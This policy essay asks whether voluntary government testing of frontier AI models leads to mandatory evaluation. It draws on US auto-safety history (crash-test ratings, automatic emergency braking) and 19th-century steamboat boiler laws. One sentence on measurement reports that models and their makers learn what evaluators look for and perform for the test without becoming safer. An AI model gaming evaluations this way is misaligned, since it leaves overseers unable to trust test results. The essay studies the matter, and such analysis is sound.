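# Voluntary government AI testing as a step toward mandatory evaluation

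## The argument for building test capacity before requiring tests

A government AI evaluation is a structured test by a public body of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. The small US office responsible for this work, called the US institute here, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its British counterpart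 is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

Neither body can force a company to hand over a model. Some people who want governments to have that power still think governments should set up public testers first, on voluntary terms, and add compulsion later. Others who also want it fear that a voluntary arrangement will become entrenched and replace binding rules. The two camps disagree about the effects of voluntary testing, so the history of other technologies offers at least a partial test of their claims.

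### What happens in a test, and what the law requires

Besides asking a model questions, evaluators have to experiment with the software around it to find the set-up that brings out its best performance, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it brute-forced an answer or failed only because the question was faulty. The results also depend on which version of the model they test, since evaluators learn little about what a model knows of nerve agents if it refuses to discuss them. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that developers sometimes give the US government's testing institute models with reduced safety guardrails for this purpose. By May 2026 the government institute had completed more than 40 assessments, and five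 developers had agreed to take part: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

"Voluntary" means that a developer may decline without legal penalty. The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is written this way. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, with the help of a classified benchmark, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers "would be able to" give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order sets no penalty for declining, though a company that also wants federal contracts may feel less free to do so.

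A mandate is a legal duty to be tested, to pass a test, or both. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, comes much closer to a duty to pass. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would give the NSA access before release, the agency would have 30 days to review the model and could take 30 more, and deployment would generally depend on carrying out its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model. The think tank Third Way, in *Check Before Launch*, wants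 any model that fails to be kept off the market.

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to codify the US institute, which would write it into statute so that only Congress could abolish it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Codifying it would not require any developer to submit a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that under the bill the institute could do "something similar to what they're really doing but maybe a little bit better".

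### Five steps from a voluntary tester to a legal duty

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) gave an early version of the incremental argument. They wanted governments to build their own capacity to measure AI so that they could regulate faster when needed. Without that capacity, they predicted, new products would catch policymakers by surprise and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". They proposed that governments test only what any customer could buy, without seeking privileged access to companies' models.

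The fullest statement is more recent. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, start from four assumptions:

- AI could transform society on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or what risks they will bring.
- A technology with that much military importance will inevitably come under some government oversight.
- A competent institution takes years to build.

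If all four premises hold, a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. Governments should therefore spend almost without limit on testing capacity now and hold off on restrictive rules.

None of these authors promises that voluntary tests will turn into compulsory ones. Advocates who hope for that need a longer chain:

1. A voluntary body attracts skilled staff and gets access to models.
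2. It develops tests.
3. The tests become trusted.
4. A crisis or a vote creates demand for rules.
5. The law adopts the tests and the body.

Step 1 fails if the body cannot pay people, retain them or keep its access. Federal salaries reach a maximum of around $250,000, a fraction of what industry offers, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The US institute has still drawn some strong researchers, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But the Institute for Progress puts the US institute's funding at about $15 million a year, against the $84 million it would need to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. Its leadership has also been unstable. The White House removed one director in April 2026, four days into the job, and his successor resigned after a few months. In November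 the post still had no permanent holder, according to the Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The institute could also lose its access, because developers grant it voluntarily and an embarrassing test result would give them a motive to stop.

The Institute for Progress expects that evaluators, once they have built a set of tests, can run it for many years before it needs major updates, which looks optimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, AI systems that improve themselves, or even help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. Good tests can also become unreliable. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that models and the firms that build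 them learn what evaluators look for and perform for the test, without necessarily becoming any safer. If they are right, step 2 is never finished, and a statute that requires a particular test could lock in the wrong one.

Tests need to be believed as well as accurate. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the US institute from publishing its model assessments. In August, after reports that the White House would not release its voluntary testing framework either, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank not inclined to favor regulators, objected in *Cato's Londoño* (2026) that an unpublished framework "Won't Reassure Anyone". By November officials had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the institute's findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others expect the move to bring it prominence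 and money. Step 3 is probably the weakest at present, since few legislators can come to rely on unpublished findings.

Step 4 depends on events, and some recent ones have helped. Bullock, borrowing a phrase, described AI lawmaking to Transformer as "punctuated equilibria", in which long quiet periods are broken by short bursts of legislation after something frightening happens. The November 2026 midterm elections, which gave Democrats both houses of Congress, may have started such a burst (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of respondents rated AI and data centers as crucial or major in deciding their vote for Congress. But the poll combined the two subjects in one question, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to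 restrict data centers. Much of this anger may concern land and electricity prices, which model evaluations will not address. Public demand can also arrive before the tests are ready, or a politician can respond to it with another promise, as Trump did in September 2026 when he asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.

Finally, Congress could require tests but assign them to a body other than the US institute. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would give them to the NSA. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put a compulsory program in the Department of Energy. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in favor of the Obernolte–Trahan approach, would have independent verifiers do the testing while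 the institute helped define acceptable risk. Under any of these designs, another agency could preserve the institute's work by adopting its methods and hiring its staff, but nothing obliges it to.

The five steps affect one another, so their odds shouldn't be multiplied as if they were independent. A scare that creates demand for rules also tends to bring the testers money and attention. The government's chaotic response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, prompted talk in Congress of giving the US institute more authority and perhaps moving it elsewhere in government. So step 4 can repair step 1 if enough of the institution remains when the scare comes.

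### The case that voluntary testing gets in the way

The rival argument uses most of the same facts. Its first claim is that a voluntary body reduces the pressure for a law, because politicians can point to the body, and companies to their participation, as evidence of action. Researchers call this crowding out, and the evidence on it comes mostly from fields other than AI. In AI policy, the specific fear is federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accused the White House and the tech industry of lobbying for a bill to "preempt and replace state laws with a set of merely voluntary commitments", as quoted by MacKenzie in *Representatives Lieu, Obernolte Introduce AI Bill*. California and New York already require frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. If a voluntary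 federal scheme displaced those laws, the country would have fewer binding rules than before. Carson argues that "Act I needs to be mandatory testing and evaluation".

The next claim is that testers depend on the companies for their models and usually for technical help. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that under OpenAI's proposal, the US institute would even develop the missing evaluation methods with the firms it tests. Officials in that position have reasons to keep the firms content. Some remedies for the funding problem would increase this dependence. For example, the Institute for Progress supports a foundation through which industry and philanthropies could help fund parts of NIST, including the institute. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that, historically, self-regulation fails when commercial incentives and public safety diverge.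 That may be so, but voluntary testing by a public body is not quite self-regulation, because the body's staff do not profit from a launch.

The remaining claim is that Congress will write the voluntary body into law in a form that rules out compulsion. Some support comes from the Future of AI Innovation Act, which senators revived in February 2026 and which would authorize the US institute to develop voluntary standards with industry, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). But a statute that authorizes voluntary standards does not prevent a later one from requiring tests. The June executive order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause gives officials no power to compel tests, but Congress could still do so. Only an express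 ban, or a preemption clause aimed at the states, would rule out compulsion in the way the rival argument predicts, so the claim has to be checked bill by bill.

Winter and Bullock observe that regulatory regimes are harder to change, and more dependent on early choices, than people expect. They use this to argue against early, restrictive rules, but it applies just as well to a voluntary regime, which also acquires staff, habits and beneficiaries.

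Opponents of regulation seem to doubt that voluntary testing will stay voluntary. After the June order, a commentator quoted in BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) wrote that "general fears that a voluntary system will later become mandatory remain". The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order voluntary in form but pointed to the institutional structure it builds. Bullock (2026) concedes that to a libertarian his proposal looks like giving the government a tool and promising that it will not look for things to use it on. The opponents' fear is weak evidence for the five-step chain, because people who dislike regulation generally warn of slippery slopes.

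A stronger argument is that the president may have lacked the legal power to require testing. When the administration was first considering a review system for frontier models, Lawfare found it unclear what authority would let a president compel developers to take part, while existing law did allow a voluntary testing period. Without Congress, the executive branch had clear authority to run only a voluntary program. That program cannot have displaced a mandate that the president had no clear power to impose. It may still displace one that Congress would otherwise have passed, and this is where the two arguments disagree.

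Some people support both approaches. Carson, who wants mandatory testing in Act I, also praised the Future of AI Innovation Act in endorsements published by the Office of Senator Young (2026).

### Following, causing and improving a mandate

If Congress requires tests in a few years, supporters of the voluntary program will claim credit, and they could mean three different things by that.

People who call voluntary testing a step toward a mandate could mean only that the mandate came after the program. Dates are enough to establish that, though they need checking, even for the usual precedent, crash-test ratings for cars. But the order of events shows very little about whether the program helped bring about the mandate, since a disaster might have produced the law with or without the testers.

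The program caused the mandate only if the law would otherwise have failed or passed much later. Evidence for this would have to come from the political record, such as legislators who changed their minds and cited test results, or companies that dropped their opposition because they were already taking the tests. If earlier bills show that a mandate was close to passing before the program began, the program deserves less credit. The best evidence would be a comparison with a place that faced the same pressure but had no voluntary tester. The same kinds of records can also show the program crowding out a mandate, for instance when a sponsor shelves a bill and cites the voluntary program as the reason, or when companies cite their participation as a reason not to change the law.

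A voluntary program can also improve a mandate that was coming anyway. Signs of this include statutory tests that match the voluntary ones, staff who move from the voluntary program to the mandatory one, and a short gap between enactment and the first enforceable test. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 without such preparation, and the Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

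Winter and Bullock argue mainly that preparation will make government oversight of transformative AI competent. They assume that some oversight is inevitable, and the value of a voluntary testing body depends largely on whether they are right. If they are, the body can be very valuable even if it does nothing to hasten oversight. Otherwise, it could get better at testing for years while companies remain free to ignore it. A voluntary program might also delay a law while improving it, in which case its value depends on how much harm occurs in the meantime. AI changes so fast that a delay of a few years is a serious drawback.

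The Gottheimer–Lawler bill shows that one of the three claims can hold without the others. If it passed, it would follow several years of voluntary testing, but there is little evidence so far that the testing caused it. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot substitute for national security oversight, which treats the existing program as a gap to fill rather than a success to build on. The evidence that testing improved the bill is also weak. The initial review, which the NSA would conduct, lasts 30 days, the same as the access period in the June order. The drafters may have borrowed the figure, but 30 is a round number that they could have chosen independently.

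## US car safety: federal standards came before crash-test ratings

The usual precedent for building up government testing first and requiring it later is the car. In its November 2026 report on the US institute, the Associated Press contrasted AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. NHTSA crashes cars with dummies inside, analyzes the data, publishes it and prescribes national standards. Read as a history, that list suggests that the crash tests came first and the binding rules followed. The dates run the other way:

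- **1962 and 1963:** Congress requires brake fluid and seat belts on sale in the United States to meet federal standards.
- **1964:** Congress requires safety devices in the cars that the federal government buys.
- **1966:** Congress orders binding safety standards for all new vehicles, with the first set due in January 1967.
- **1972:** Congress passes the consumer-information law behind NHTSA's crash-test program, the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP).
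- **1979:** NHTSA publishes the first NCAP crash results.

Carmakers had been subject to binding federal standards for more than a decade before the government gave shoppers crash-test results for individual models.

### Purchasing standards and the first mandate

A federal purchasing rule that stopped short of a mandate on carmakers preceded the 1966 law. In August 1964 the U.S. Congress (1964) barred the federal government from buying passenger vehicles that lacked the safety devices specified by the Administrator of General Services, who runs federal purchasing. Carmakers could ignore the specifications if they were willing to lose the government as a customer. The administrator had a year to publish them, and the ban would begin a year and ninety days after that.

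Two years later, the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* told the Secretary of Commerce to set standards for every new vehicle. The first set had to be "based upon existing safety standards" and was due by January 31, 1967, less than five months after the act became law. New and revised standards were due a year later. The agency, which the same act created, could not have designed and validated a full set of new tests in five months, so Congress let it start with existing work. The act does not name the existing standards, but the obvious candidates were the government's purchasing specifications and the industry's own engineering standards, and the first federal standards drew on both. The act also kept the brake-fluid and seat-belt standards in force.

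This is the best support that car safety offers for preparing before a mandate. The purchasing specifications improved a law that was coming anyway by giving a new regulator something to enforce almost at once. But they probably contributed more text than experience. If the administrator took the whole year to publish, the purchasing ban would have begun in late November 1966, more than two months after the general act became law, so Congress could hardly have been waiting to see how the government's own cars performed.

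The purchasing law also seems unlikely to have caused the general one. The usual explanation for the 1966 act is public alarm over road deaths, which Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had increased the year before.

After the 1966 act made safety standards mandatory, the federal purchasing program seems to have stopped setting stricter ones. The act still let governments require better performance in the vehicles they bought, but in 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the purchasing agency "again" write advanced standards for federal cars, above those that applied to everyone. A mandate can absorb the program that came before it and leave nobody working on the next set of requirements. NCAP later took over part of that work.

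### How a standard and a rating work

A federal safety standard is a legal minimum. Under the 1966 act it had to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use "objective terms". In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back a rule because its crash-test dummy was specified too loosely to meet that last condition. The manufacturer certifies that a car meets every applicable standard and attaches a permanent label to it, and the government does not test or approve the car before it goes on sale. The act let the government inspect factories, demand records and ask a court to stop sales. It also set a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, with a maximum of $400,000 for a related series. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill on AI would instead put a government review before release.

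The act also barred states from keeping a different rule on the same aspect of a car's performance once a federal standard took effect. This preemption applied only where a binding federal standard existed, unlike the federal preemption that Brad Carson fears for AI. Meeting a federal standard also did not exempt a carmaker from common-law liability.

NCAP rests on a different statute, the Motor Vehicle Information and Cost Savings Act of 1972, which was meant to help people compare cars before buying. NHTSA buys a car, drives it into a barrier with instrumented dummies in the front seats and publishes what happened to them. The early NCAP frontal tests ran at 35 miles per hour, compared with 30 in the federal standard. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so the car had to absorb about 36% more energy. A car that did badly could still be sold, because the law required only that it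 meet the federal standard.

Carmakers cannot opt out of NCAP, because NHTSA can test any car a dealer will sell it. They can only choose whether to improve the design in response to the result, so NCAP is not really voluntary testing as AI policy uses the term. Whittlestone and Clark's proposal that governments test only AI systems any customer could buy is close to this arrangement, whereas the US institute's pre-release testing needs the developer's permission.

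Insurers run their own crash-test ratings through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Since 1995 the institute has published ratings from a 40-mile-per-hour crash in which only part of the car's front end hits the barrier. These ratings have no legal force either, but they reach the same shoppers.

In a January 2017 Federal Register notice, NHTSA wrote that for several decades it had used NCAP to encourage crash protection "above and beyond" what the standards required. That is the agency's view of its own program, and carmakers had other reasons to improve their designs, including lawsuits and competition.

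Two newer technologies, electronic stability control (which helps a driver keep control in a skid) and rear-visibility systems, each reached only about 70% of vehicles while they were part of NCAP, according to NHTSA's 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. Ratings can apparently get a technology into most cars and still leave a large minority without it. NHTSA eventually made both technologies compulsory.

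### Automatic emergency braking: the voluntary steps came first

Automatic emergency braking later followed the order that supporters of incremental AI testing have in mind, with voluntary measures before a mandate. It uses radar or cameras to detect an imminent collision. It warns the driver, applies the brakes if the driver does nothing, and adds force if the driver brakes too gently.

NHTSA began testing such systems in 2010. It listed the warning as a recommended technology in NCAP from model year 2011, and in November 2015 it decided to add the two braking functions from model year 2018. A recommendation was a mild incentive, because NCAP would note that a car had the technology but would not change the car's overall score. In December 2015 NHTSA proposed letting braking performance raise the score too.

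Meanwhile, NHTSA and IIHS were negotiating with carmakers. Ten companies promised in September 2015 to fit the systems, and by March 2016 the number had grown to 20, which together accounted for more than 99% of US light-vehicle sales. They agreed to make the warning and the first braking function standard on virtually all cars and lighter trucks by September 1, 2022, and on somewhat heavier trucks by September 2025. They also agreed to report their progress every year.

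Between the two announcements, in January 2016, three advocacy groups asked NHTSA for a binding rule instead. Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen argued that the technology was mature, that neither NCAP nor the commitment was enforceable, and that the commitment was too weak. It left out the second braking function, omitted some of NCAP's performance requirements and relaxed others. The groups called the commitment a "backroom deal" in Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Advocates Demand Federal Agency Act on Auto Safety Petition*. That was a little unfair, since NHTSA had put minutes of the meetings in a public docket and met several safety groups in January. But the three groups were not in the meetings with the carmakers, and the commitment went ahead without the tests they wanted.

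The advocates sued after a follow-up letter in May 2016 brought no decision. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, said in Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* that voluntary standards "protect manufacturers, not consumers".

NHTSA denied the petition in January 2017. Its notice gave eight reasons, and most of them depended on the voluntary program:

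- NCAP was already encouraging carmakers to install the systems, and the commitment and private ratings were adding to its effect.
- Together these measures would produce benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule.
- With the measures in place, NHTSA had no evidence of a market failure, which federal policy expects an agency to identify before it regulates.
- A rule would delay standard fitting by as many as three years, possibly more. By an IIHS estimate, having the systems three years earlier would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries.

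NHTSA added that it had more urgent rules to write and could start on this one later if it proved necessary.

The regulator cited the voluntary program as a reason to refuse a formal request for a mandate, which is very clear evidence of crowding out. The refusal wasn't necessarily a mistake. If the commitment really would put the brakes into cars years sooner, a regulator that cared only about safety might have made the same choice.

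Congress overrode that choice in November 2021, ten months before the commitment's main deadline, when it ordered NHTSA to write a rule. NHTSA issued one in 2024. The three instruments asked for quite different things:

| Instrument | What it covered | Performance | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCAP recommendation | Warning from model year 2011, both braking functions from 2018 | NCAP's own track tests | None |
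| 2016 commitment | Warning and the first braking function | Low-speed braking, up to about 25 mph | None |
| 2024 rule | Warning, both braking functions and pedestrian detection | No contact with a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph; pedestrian tests in daylight and darkness | Binding from September 2029, which NHTSA now proposes to change to 2031 |

### Did the commitment speed up fitting or delay the rule?

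The carmakers largely kept their promise. About 90% of new light vehicles made in 2022 had automatic braking, according to NHTSA. By the end of 2023, all 20 companies had reached at least 95%, according to a Reuters story published by Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Those rates are higher than the 70% that stability control and rear visibility reached under NCAP, which suggests that the commitment itself increased adoption. The evidence is weak because the technologies differ in cost and appeal, and some carmakers would have fitted automatic braking anyway.

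NHTSA's claim that the commitment saved three years is harder to check, but the later rule allows a rough comparison. That rule took nearly eight years from Congress's order to the original compliance date in 2029. On the same schedule, a rule starting from the January 2016 petition would have taken effect in late 2023, a little over a year after the commitment's main deadline. NHTSA also wrote in 2017 that rules often took six to ten years from the first research to full implementation, which gives a date between 2022 and 2026. The commitment probably brought basic systems into cars sooner, though perhaps by less than three years.

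The petitioners had asked for more than those basic systems. Most deaths and injuries happen at speeds above the 25 miles per hour that the commitment covered. In model year 2022, only about 65% of new vehicles met NCAP's tests for braking behind another vehicle, so many cars had systems that would have failed. A rule based on those tests and binding from late 2023 would have made such systems noncompliant. Under the current timetable, carmakers face no binding performance requirement until 2029. By this estimate, the country got basic automatic braking at least a year earlier but lost about six years of enforceable performance standards, or eight if NHTSA postpones the rule.

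The loss is probably smaller than that, because a rule written in 2017 or 2018 would have been easier to meet than the one NHTSA issued in 2024. NHTSA had no draft procedure for testing pedestrian braking until November 2019. It based its case for the tougher requirements partly on cars from model years 2019 and 2020, many of which repeatedly avoided a collision at speeds above those in NCAP's tests. In 2017 it had warned that early standards might hold back a fast-changing technology. NHTSA could have issued an early rule and tightened it later, as Congress had planned in 1966, but revising rules is also slow.

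Heavy trucks are close to a control case, because the carmakers' commitment did not cover them. In October 2015 NHTSA granted a petition from safety groups to start work on a braking rule for trucks. If the commitment was the main obstacle to a rule for cars, the truck rule should have come first. Congress ordered a truck rule in 2021 and regulators proposed it in 2023, but it was still unfinished in September 2026, according to Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*. Trucks are harder to regulate, because drivers fear that a false alarm will stop an 80,000-pound vehicle in traffic, and the trucking industry has fought the proposal. But NHTSA is slow in general. Of the 22 rules that Congress ordered from it between 2012 and 2015, it had issued six by 2022, all late.

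The commitment seems both to have sped up the fitting of basic systems and to have given NHTSA a respectable reason to put off the rule for nearly five years, until Congress intervened. It is uncertain how much of that delay the commitment caused, because a rule started in January 2017 would have passed straight to an administration that wanted fewer rules, and might have ended up like the truck rule.

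The voluntary program also improved the eventual mandate. NHTSA based the rule's tests for braking behind another vehicle on the procedures it had developed for NCAP, but raised the test speeds. There is much less evidence that the program's success created demand for the rule. In 2017, NHTSA had let voluntary measures substitute for a binding standard. In 2024, it justified the rule by what those measures had failed to do, and wrote that they were meant "to supplement rather than substitute for" binding standards.

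### A binding rule that may not bind until 2031

Carmakers had fitted automatic emergency braking voluntarily, but their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned against the rule requiring it and then sued in January 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule. The companies object more to the required performance than to the equipment. They say it is unrealistic to require cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour, and they predict erratic braking that would annoy drivers.

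On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed extending major manufacturers' deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 date stands unless the agency adopts the proposal, though some trade reports treated the change as settled. NHTSA bases part of its case on preliminary NCAP tests, in which model year 2025 vehicles struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). NHTSA fears that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles, which would then be illegal to sell, according to a second Land Line article.

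A government testing program can therefore supply evidence for relaxing a mandate as well as for imposing one. The new results can be interpreted in different ways. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, concludes that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, and David Harkey, the president of IIHS, told Carrier Management (2024) that even the original five years was too long. The failure rate would be high if the requirement were too hard, but also if manufacturers had put off the expensive work while they waited to learn whether the rule would survive. The preliminary results can't easily distinguish between these explanations, though a few ordinary models passing every test would be strong evidence against the first. Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* argues that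 NHTSA had already shown the standard to be feasible, and that performance among new models was uneven.

For pedestrian braking, the mandate again came before the rating. NHTSA required it in the 2024 rule and decided to add it to NCAP only in December of that year. The agency then postponed the NCAP change by one model year, to 2027 (NHTSA, 2025).

### What carries over to AI

The history of the 1960s supports setting conditions on government purchases at least as well as it supports creating a testing institute. Federal agencies also buy AI systems, and they could write a purchasing specification without any new power over developers who don't sell to them. Congress could later extend that specification to all developers. The five-month deadline of 1966 suggests that the specification should be ready before the political opportunity arrives, since there may be little time to write one afterwards.

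NCAP is a weaker precedent for a voluntary AI institute because cars already had to meet federal safety standards when its crash tests began. A car that did poorly in the 35-mile-per-hour test still had to meet those standards. Frontier models have no equivalent federal safety standard, so a developer can release one that does badly in the US institute's tests. Publishing the results might embarrass the developer into fixing the model, but the institute has stopped publishing them.

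Ratings also depend on buyers wanting to protect themselves. NHTSA was unsure whether carmakers would respond to an NCAP rating for pedestrian braking as they had to ratings for systems that protect occupants, because pedestrian braking protects someone outside the car. The same doubt applies more strongly to the dangers that AI evaluators look for. A company choosing a coding assistant has little reason of its own to pay more for a model that is less useful to someone building a biological weapon.

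## Steamboat boilers and medicines: testing done before a disaster

When Congress passed the 1966 car-safety act, usable standards already existed. The political scientist John Kingdon developed a general theory of this kind of timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after 247 interviews with people working on federal health and transportation policy. In his account, problems, solutions and politics develop largely independently. A disaster can make people see a familiar condition as a problem. Specialists may refine a solution for years before anyone in power wants it, while elections and shifts in public mood change what legislators will accept. A law can pass when someone brings all three together during a brief opportunity, which Kingdon called a policy window.

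If the AI incidents of summer 2026 open such a window, legislators will be in a hurry, and testers with finished work could shape a law they did nothing to bring about. The theory is hard to test directly, because people usually recognize a window only after a law has passed. It is easier to compare a law's clauses with what testers already knew, and two steamboat acts and three drug laws allow that comparison.

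### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In February 1830 a boiler on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. That spring the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, had set up a committee on boiler explosions, which thought it could afford only to send questionnaires. Ingham read about the committee's work in a newspaper and offered money, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Alexander Dallas Bache, the scientist who supervised the work, estimated the cost at about $1,500. Historians generally count the Treasury's money as the first federal grant for scientific research.

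One group of experimenters built a small glass boiler, through which they could watch the water, and a larger iron one. They measured the temperature of the steam and water and checked whether the gauges showed the true water level. They also blew up boilers in an abandoned quarry. Their results contradicted three popular theories:

- **Exploding gas:** Many people believed that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. The experimenters showed that the water did not break down.
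- **Flash steam:** A reputable engineer held that water added to an overheated boiler turned instantly into high-pressure steam. In the experiments, the pressure fell, and the more water they added, the further it fell.
- **Sudden pressure:** Steamboat crews on the western rivers thought that only an abrupt rise in pressure could burst a boiler. The experimenters raised the pressure gradually and the boiler still exploded.

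They also found that metal weakened when the water no longer covered it. A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, measured how iron and copper lost strength at high temperatures. Johnson had to design his own testing machine to do this.

The institute sent its main report to the House in 1836 and the report on metals in 1837. It recommended that the government inspect and certify boilers, set minimum standards for equipment and crews, and punish violations.

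### The 1838 act required inspection without a test

The Senate passed a bill in January 1838, but the House still had not done so when the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati that April. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) gives a death toll of 151, though other accounts put it higher. The explosion pushed the House into passing a bill too.

A law that the U.S. Congress enacted in July 1838 required federal judges to appoint inspectors, who had to examine each steamboat boiler every six months and give their opinion on whether it was "sound and fit for use". Congress did not specify how they should determine this. Inspectors earned only the five dollars that owners paid them per examination, so one who failed boats risked losing customers. The act required owners to file a certificate but did not expressly bar a boat whose certificate was unfavorable.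 Its tougher clauses applied after an accident. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years of hard labor, and in a lawsuit a burst boiler counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise.

The institute had completed its research, and Langlois and colleagues think it influenced the act. But the act adopted the recommended inspections and penalties and left out most of the technical standards, the part that depended on experiments. Alabama had required steamboat inspections in 1826. Nine days before the inspection act, Congress authorized another round of testing, this time of inventions meant to make boilers safer.

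### The 1852 act and its sources

The act of August 30, 1852 was much stricter. Each year an inspector had to fill the boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times its permitted working pressure. Because water hardly compresses, a weak boiler would leak or crack during this test without exploding violently, as it could under steam. The U.S. Congress set a maximum working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch for a new high-pressure boiler of standard size and required stamped iron plates of a minimum thickness. The pumps had to keep the water at least four inches above the flues (the hot pipes running through the boiler) even when the boat was not moving. Nine salaried supervising inspectors oversaw the local boards, which also licensed engineers and pilots. A passenger steamer had to comply to get its papers.

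Several of the act's main ideas were older than the Franklin Institute's program, although the act looks like that program turned into law. In 1817 a Philadelphia committee recommended testing boilers the way gunmakers tested barrels, and locking one safety valve so that the crew could not tamper with it. A failed House bill of 1832 would have paid for inspections with federal money and banned raising steam on a stopped boat without enough water. The experiments gave the water rule a physical explanation, and Johnson's measurements probably helped with the rules on iron. But Congress could have written a fairly strong act before the experiments were finished.

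The clause with the clearest link to the laboratory required fusible alloys, metals that melt at a chosen temperature and so release steam or set off an alarm. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, traces it to Bache's committee, which had studied the alloys used in French boilers and found that pressure could squeeze out some of their ingredients, making them unreliable. Bache proposed enclosing the alloy in a tube and guided the inventor Cadwallader Evans in developing such a device. By 1855 the Treasury had installed it on hundreds of boats. It had worked well enough in experiments, but conditions on a working steamboat were harsher, and engineers called the devices "intolerable nuisances". The Treasury paid chemists to try to fix the alloy, but by the early 1860s the device had fallen out of use.

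### Why an effective law took sixteen years

Part of the explanation is that few people had read the results. Outside its own journal, the institute printed only 500 copies of the report, and debates over reforming the 1838 act show that people were still confused about why boilers exploded. In 1849 the commissioner of patents printed 10,000 copies of a new study that included long extracts from the report, which may have helped bring about the 1852 act. But Congress received the original report in 1836, so poor circulation among steamboat crews cannot explain why legislators passed such a weak law in 1838.

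Many legislators doubted that the federal government should be involved. Daniel Webster said he heard one colleague sum up the general view as "Let the Government attend to its own business". *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper on the steamboat acts, lists opposition from owners and disagreement about the causes of explosions among the obstacles, but treats doubts about property rights and federal power as the most serious. Experiments that could settle an argument about hydrogen could not resolve whether the Constitution let Congress inspect a private boat.

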